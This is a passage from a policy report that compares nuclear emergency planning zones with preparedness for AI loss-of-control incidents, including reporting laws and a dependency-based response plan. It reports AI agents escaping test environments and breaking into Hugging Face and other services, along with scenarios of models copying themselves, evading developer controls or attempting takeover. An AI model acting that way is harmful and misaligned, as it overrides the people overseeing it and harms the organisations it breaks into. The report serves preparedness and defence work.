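In Mengesha's main proposal, the actions come from a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. One scenario might involve a model that copies itself out of its developer's network but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating the threshold for acting, the action they would take and the resources set aside for it.

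The authority would then compare the plans. A developer's plan might rely on a cloud company to disconnect certain servers within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable alone, so the conflict is visible only when the two are read together. Mengesha also expects openness to make companies more willing to act. In experiments on climate cooperation, players who had to pay jointly to avoid a catastrophe stopped cooperating when they were unsure where the danger threshold lay. Seeing what others have promised would make companies less uncertain about what others will do, but not about where the threshold lies.

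The registry is the proposal closest to an offsite plan, because it gives a role to organisations the developer doesn't control. It differs from an offsite plan in how strictly it would be enforced. Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough without legal commitment, and suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if its own trigger was met and it failed to act. Mengesha concedes that organisations could file impressive plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. The NRC's "can and will be taken" test addresses this danger, and the Shoreham dispute showed how much force the test had.

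*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous abilities in AI models to the US government, comes closest to borrowing the legal force of nuclear emergency planning rules. It recommends that developers write response plans for such abilities and build working relationships with the agencies involved. It also suggests that the government could require developers to submit their plans to an agency, with substantial penalties for those that don't. It cites as one precedent the NRC rule that an applicant for an operating licence must include plans for coping with emergencies. The proposal borrows only the requirement for a company plan, leaving out the state and local plans, and does not settle which agency would receive the documents.

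In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes making society better able to withstand a shutdown of computing, networks or power, through more secure supplies of food and medicine and more backup power. Authorities might need to order such a shutdown in the most serious cases, but they will hesitate if they expect it to be ruinous, because the shutdown itself would cause great harm. These measures would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt that an AI system will ever escape control.

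Gruetzemacher's explicit nuclear comparison uses another feature of the plant, the rapid reactor shutdown called a scram, as a model for automatic cut-offs in AI systems. The hospital evacuations at Fukushima are a closer parallel to the broader argument, because preparation could have made the same evacuations much less dangerous.

### What a simulated crisis found missing

RAND has also tested how American officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares decisions for the president. They had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

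Participants first struggled to identify the attacker. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they had no quick way to find out who was responsible. A county beside a reactor doesn't have this problem, because it knows where a release is coming from. Participants prioritised three things they lacked: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand the attack, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

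Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI. That judgement partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had already spread widely before the meeting began. Four runs of one scenario cannot show how likely such an attack is or how well a prepared government would do. The finding about the missing plan is more robust because it would also apply to a slower attack, when a plan would be more likely to help.

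### What the law requires

Legislators have so far mainly borrowed the duty to report. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) includes Illinois among the states with such laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, including deadlines.

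| Jurisdiction | Deadline for reporting | Duty to plan a response |
|---|---|---|
| California | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | Large developers must publish how they will identify and respond to critical incidents |
| New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| EU (code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Developers must have a safety and security framework |
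| China | 1 to 4 hours for most operators, for serious cybersecurity incidents | Network operators must have cybersecurity emergency plans; separate guidance covers generative AI |

California's threshold for reporting AI incidents is high. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the event did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. Nuclear operators must report even an "unusual event", the lowest emergency class. If AI developers have to report only once someone is hurt or about to be, the government will learn little from near misses.

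China has gone furthest in treating AI as a matter for emergency managers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidance issued that September defines four levels of severity for incidents at generative AI services and covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery. But it is only guidance, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. They propose mostly preventive measures, in which developers commit to safeguards that take effect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. They compare these commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Emergency planning zones are more like fire escapes, since they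 are meant to protect people once an accident has happened.

Set against the nuclear model, the proposals and laws cover some functions much better than others.

| Function | Nuclear practice | Closest AI proposal | AI law or official guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning basis | Distances, times and releases that cover many kinds of accident | Library of scenarios (Mengesha) | The EU code asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have defined |
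| Graded classes | Four classes, each with set actions | Three severity classes with matching responses (Gruetzemacher) | Four severity levels in Chinese guidance |
| Notification | 15 minutes to state and local authorities | 24 hours to a federal agency (Ortega) | Hours in China; 1 to 15 days elsewhere |
| Assigned offsite duties | State and local governments have named roles | If-then plans from cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies (Mengesha) | None specific to AI in the California, New York or EU rules |
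| Exercises | Simulated accident every two years, with federal evaluators | Regular government drills (Wasil and colleagues) | No compulsory joint exercise in the California, New York or EU rules |
| Licence condition | No full-power licence without adequate plans | Plans submitted to an agency, with penalties (*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*) | China requires a security assessment before public release, but does not make release depend on an offsite plan |

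The largest gap is in offsite duties. The first of the 16 nuclear planning standards listed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power and Emergency Preparedness* requires that the plant owner and the state and local organisations within the zones be assigned their main responsibilities. California law requires AI developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a dangerous incident, but it does not specify what the office, a hospital or a power company should then do. The office coordinates the state's planning around Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, so it has experience with plans that assign these duties.

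### Does reform need an accident first?

Emergency planning zones existed as advice before the Three Mile Island accident, but the NRC made them compulsory only afterward. Ortega gives other examples of rules that followed disasters, including new fire-safety requirements after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant and reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many researchers likewise expect governments to accept costly AI rules only after a harmful incident or a near miss.

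Mengesha replies that AI preparedness cannot wait. Nuclear regulators built trust and common procedures over decades, learning from failures as they went. AI incidents may become more severe while leaving less time to respond, so waiting to learn from the first serious one could mean accepting great harm. This is a strong argument about what governments should do, but it doesn't show that they will do it. The history of Three Mile Island is evidence about how governments behave, so it doesn't contradict Mengesha's advice.

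The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, appeals to the AI industry's self-interest, arguing that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear power and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the accidents, because orders for American reactors had already collapsed by 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Still, a developer might reasonably prefer that rules be written before a disaster rather than during the backlash.

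The accident that changed nuclear planning was also much milder than the word "disaster" implies. Fear, confusion and visibly unprepared local governments were enough to bring about the rule. The NRC had two distances ready to adopt because the task force had already done its calculations. This is a good reason to work out the details of an AI plan even while no legislature wants to require it.

California fits this pattern quite well. The state passed its reporting law in 2025 without a disaster, so modest rules evidently don't need one. Stronger proposals came in November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. They include wider incident reporting, verified protocols for shutting models down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is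 getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Congress could also supersede them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

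## Where does the geographic analogy fail, and what could replace distance?

A circle on a map is useful for reactor planning for six reasons. The hazard starts at a known site. Harm falls with distance. Some time passes between the warning and the exposure, even if only half an hour. Planners can bound the range of accidents, because a reactor core can't release more radioactive material than it contains. They know which protective actions work and use the projected dose as a measurable trigger for them. And the people at risk live under state and county governments, to which the law can assign duties.

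Reactors meet these conditions only roughly, as the contamination of Iitate showed. AI incidents vary widely in how many they meet. The table compares the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a theft of model weights, and an emergency shutdown of a data centre on which hospitals or utilities depend.

| Premise | Break-in at Hugging Face | Theft of model weights | Data-centre shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
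| Known site | Yes, but nobody identified it until 20 July | Only until the copy leaves | Yes |
| Harm falls with distance | No | No | In part |
| Time between warning and harm | None for the break-in; some for later misuse of stolen data | Perhaps weeks, if the developer notices | Yes, if it is safe to wait |
| Bounded range of accidents | Poorly | In part, from tests of the model | Yes, except for how long it lasts |
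| Known action and measurable trigger | Action only | Clear trigger, few good actions | Both |
| Authorities with power to assign duties | Yes, but they had assigned none that applied | Not where the thief is abroad | Mostly |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By 16 July, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, told law enforcement and published a notice, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which one. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence the next day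 that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

The hazard had an owner and a physical location, but for about a week neither company knew who owned it or where it was. A reactor operator may badly misjudge an accident, but is unlikely to think it is happening at someone else's plant.

Distance from OpenAI's offices or servers would not have helped anyone identify the five affected organisations. Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into one account on each of four other online services, and OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July (OpenAI, 2026).

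The outside investigation covers little of the response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines events from 26 June to 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the break-in. The investigators, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, had also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. It is therefore still unclear whether the company could have warned anyone sooner, although it accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

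One protective action worked even without a warning. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let software log in to an account. A thief can use a stolen token weeks later, so replacing it helps even after the intruder has gone. Similarly, officials can still act on the food pathway around a reactor after the radioactive cloud has passed.

Planning could also have prevented a problem Hugging Face had when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A smaller organisation might not have had the computers to run it. A prior agreement with a model provider would have helped, much as beds arranged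 in advance would have helped the hospital patients at Fukushima.

The trigger for reporting was the weakest part. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California Assembly analysis sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer would have to establish all of this before it knew whether it had to report, and Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to supply that information.

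California had authority over OpenAI and used it four months later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the company's practices a public nuisance and asked a court to order changes and take away any profits from those practices. OpenAI answered that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. The suit may change how OpenAI runs its next test, but it came too late to give anyone a job to do in July.

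### A theft of model weights

If an intruder copies the weights of a developer's best model, the theft starts at a known site, but the copy can be on another continent the same day. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone who holds a model can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. The harm then depends on what the thief wants to do, and a hospital next door to the developer is in no more danger than one in Singapore.

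Planners would still know something about the worst case, because developers test their models for dangerous abilities. The results serve roughly the same purpose as a reactor's inventory of radioactive material, which is to give an idea of what could get out. They are a weaker guide, because a thief may draw out abilities that the tests missed.

There may also be more time to respond than in a reactor accident, because a thief has to set the model up and choose a use for it, which could take weeks. No one can recall the stolen copy, but the developer still has the original and can use this time if it notices the theft. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer could use it to find flaws in the software that power companies run and help fix them before the thief attacks.

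A confirmed theft is a much clearer trigger than "loss of control", since it either happened or it didn't. California's definition of a critical safety incident begins with unauthorised access to a model, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the weeks when a response would have been useful have passed. Arnold and Llerena are right that theft should be reported whether or not anyone has been harmed.

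If the thief or the victims are abroad, no American authority can assign them duties. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries give each other notice of dangerous AI incidents through an adaptation of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments agreed in 1986 after Chernobyl, is a closer precedent. A treaty like that can ensure that countries warn each other, but each would still need its own plan for responding.

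### Shutting down a data centre

In the third case, the protective measure itself creates the hazard. To stop an AI system that nobody controls, Gruetzemacher proposes cutting off what it needs to run, starting with isolating particular systems and moving on to networks, computing and, in the worst cases, electricity. If the authorities ordered a large data centre to close, they could disrupt the hospitals and water company that rely on it.

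Much of the geographic analogy holds here. The building has an address, an operator and a power supply, and local officials can visit it. Many of the hospitals are probably in a few states whose governments already license them. But customers can also be far away. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud data centres in northern Virginia disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's website.

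Someone has to order the shutdown, so there can be time to warn the people it will hurt. But the AI system may use that time to copy itself elsewhere. Delaying the shutdown to protect people could make the hazard worse, as with the delayed venting at Fukushima.

In this case, downtime is a fair counterpart to radiation dose. People who plan for computer failures use the "maximum tolerable downtime", the longest a service can be off before the damage becomes unacceptable. It might be an hour for a hospital's medication records and a week for its payroll. Like a protective action guide, it is a number an organisation can set before an emergency.

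The length of the outage is harder to bound. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities must eliminate the AI system before they restore service, since it might otherwise restart from dormant copies on other devices. A hospital prepared to run on backup systems for a day could be in trouble after a week. Food deliveries ran into similar trouble when Japan's order to stay indoors dragged on.

### The wider argument over nuclear analogies

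Most published arguments about nuclear analogies for AI concern weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works and finds that they cover four subjects: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last comes close to emergency planning, and the works on it are fairly optimistic about borrowing from the nuclear case.

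The critics are mainly arguing against an international agency that would control AI as the IAEA helps control nuclear material. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 AI Frontiers essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no equivalent of enriched uranium that a group of countries could withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero add that no hard line separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one.

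In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich is less sure that nuclear technology ever had such a line. Röhrlich explains that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where harmless use ended, and that governments had to negotiate the answer. Röhrlich takes lessons from that history but warns against treating it as a blueprint.

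Among the defenders, *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) draws on the period to call for clear federal rules. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, is closer to the subject of power plants. It criticises AI companies for comparing their products to nuclear hazards while lobbying against regulation, and argues that they should "take the analogy to completion" by accepting the safety practices that go with it.

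The critics make a strong case against using the methods of nuclear nonproliferation to stop AI from spreading. Their case is weaker against emergency planning, which assumes that prevention has failed. If nobody can contain a stolen model, the people it might harm need a plan even more. AI's many uses are a bigger problem for planners, because they multiply the accidents planners would have to consider.

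### Following dependencies instead of miles

The zones could still work as a template without distance. The 1978 task force used distance to limit an otherwise endless planning problem, and any other measure that did so would serve the same purpose. Distance was itself partly a stand-in for how large a dose people would get and how soon.

Nuclear planning also never relied on distance alone. NUREG-0396, for example, has a rule on dairy plants outside the 50-mile zone. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Food Protection Guide for Emergency Managers* (2017) covers more of the supply chain. It has officials work out how many food-processing plants an accident has affected, how farmers would obtain and pay for clean animal feed, and how the feed would reach farms under restriction.

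Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to plan for AI in a similar way. The paper builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied Three Mile Island and concluded that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI incidents to spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and wants firms, utilities and local governments to prepare, not just the national government. Perrow's argument also implies that no list of dependencies will be complete.

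In this report's own example of a dependency-based plan, which uses invented numbers, a frontier developer tests its models in a data centre in Ohio. The cloud company that owns the building also serves 12 hospitals and a water utility from it.

The plan replaces the 10-mile and 50-mile zones with an inner and an outer list. An organisation goes on the inner list if an attack by the developer's system, or a shutdown, could seriously harm it within 24 hours, or if others on the list would need its help in that time. The inner list therefore includes the cloud company, the hospitals, the utility, the state emergency office, a federal cybersecurity agency and the online services that the developer uses in its tests. The outer list covers organisations that would be harmed later or only through another organisation's failure. They receive warnings through their industry's information-sharing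 centre and have no duties in the first hours.

Three events trigger notice. If a system under test makes unexplained contact with an outside network, the developer tells the cloud company and the state within an hour. If the system has entered someone else's computers, or someone has copied the model weights, the developer tells the victim within 15 minutes of confirming it and the rest of the inner list within an hour. If the developer can't stop the system with its own controls, it tells everyone on the inner list within 15 minutes, and they prepare for a shutdown.

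| Party | First hour | Next three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stops the test, cuts outside connections, preserves records | Tells victims which accounts and keys are at risk |
| Cloud company | Separates the developer's machines from those of other customers | Switches off the developer's machines if the developer can't stop the system |
| Online services | Look for intrusions and cancel exposed keys | Advise users to replace their own keys |
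| Hospitals and water utility | Call in staff and check backups | Move to backups before any wider shutdown |
| State emergency office | Confirms that every hospital has had the warning | Sends help to any that can't switch over |
| Federal agency | Asks other developers to look for the same behaviour | Advises on a wider shutdown and warns other countries |

The plan also shows how much notice a hospital needs, which is the time it takes to switch to backups minus the time it can safely go without the service. A hospital that takes three hours to switch and can manage for one needs two hours' notice. If the authorities can give only 30 minutes, the hospital must be able to switch within an hour and a half, perhaps by keeping fresh copies of its records on site. If it can't, the cloud company should move those records to machines that the shutdown would not affect. A utility that needs four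 hours to call in staff and can run its pumps by hand for three days needs no notice.

Such a plan would have been of limited help in July. Hugging Face would have been on the inner list, since OpenAI was its customer, but the four other services might not have been. OpenAI also could not have reported activity it had not noticed. A warning to developers would have been more useful. If a federal agency had passed on Hugging Face's warning on 16 July and given every frontier developer a day to search its records, OpenAI might have found its agents three days sooner, although the break-in would already have been over.

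### Would such a plan hold up?

Unlike a county's location, a company's software suppliers change often. The Wisconsin guide deals with a milder version of this problem by dating its counts of food businesses, and the developer could likewise date its lists and update them whenever a contract changes. Hidden dependencies are harder to deal with, because a hospital may buy a scheduling service without knowing that the seller rents computers in Ohio. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five had a mature system for governing AI agents, so many firms probably couldn't describe their own exposure. A practice shutdown would reveal some of these links, but not all.

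A list of hospitals that can't manage for more than an hour would also be very useful to an attacker. The names of the parties and the advice to the public could be published, while the downtimes and contact routes stay confidential. California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to the Legislature's summary of Senate Bill 53. However, outsiders can't find mistakes in a plan they can't read, and Mengesha's registry depends on comparing plans. Gruetzemacher expects preparation to also deter an AI system considering a takeover, because the system would be less certain of success. For that, the system would need to know only that a credible plan exists.

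The lack of a measured dose is a more serious weakness. Tolerable downtime works for a shutdown, but no similar number describes how dangerous an escaped agent or a stolen model is. The illustration uses events instead, and "unexplained contact" will produce false alarms. A false alarm is bearable if it leads to a telephone call but much less so if it closes a data centre, so the threshold for notice should be far lower than the one for a shutdown. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest sending government a simple notice first and the details once the emergency is over. They think many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, could allow a relaxed timetable. That seems right for a state agency collecting lessons, but a victim whose keys have been stolen needs to know within minutes.

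Finally, a plan on file may reassure everyone and then fail, as the Shoreham company's rehearsal without the county suggested its plan would. AI planners have an advantage over nuclear planners in testing their plans. Nobody can evacuate a county every two years for practice, but a hospital can switch to its backups on a quiet Sunday and time the switch, and the cloud company can disconnect the developer's machines and see what else stops working. The first hours of an attack like the one in July are much harder to rehearse, when the victim doesn't know who is attacking and the developer doesn't know that it should be making calls.
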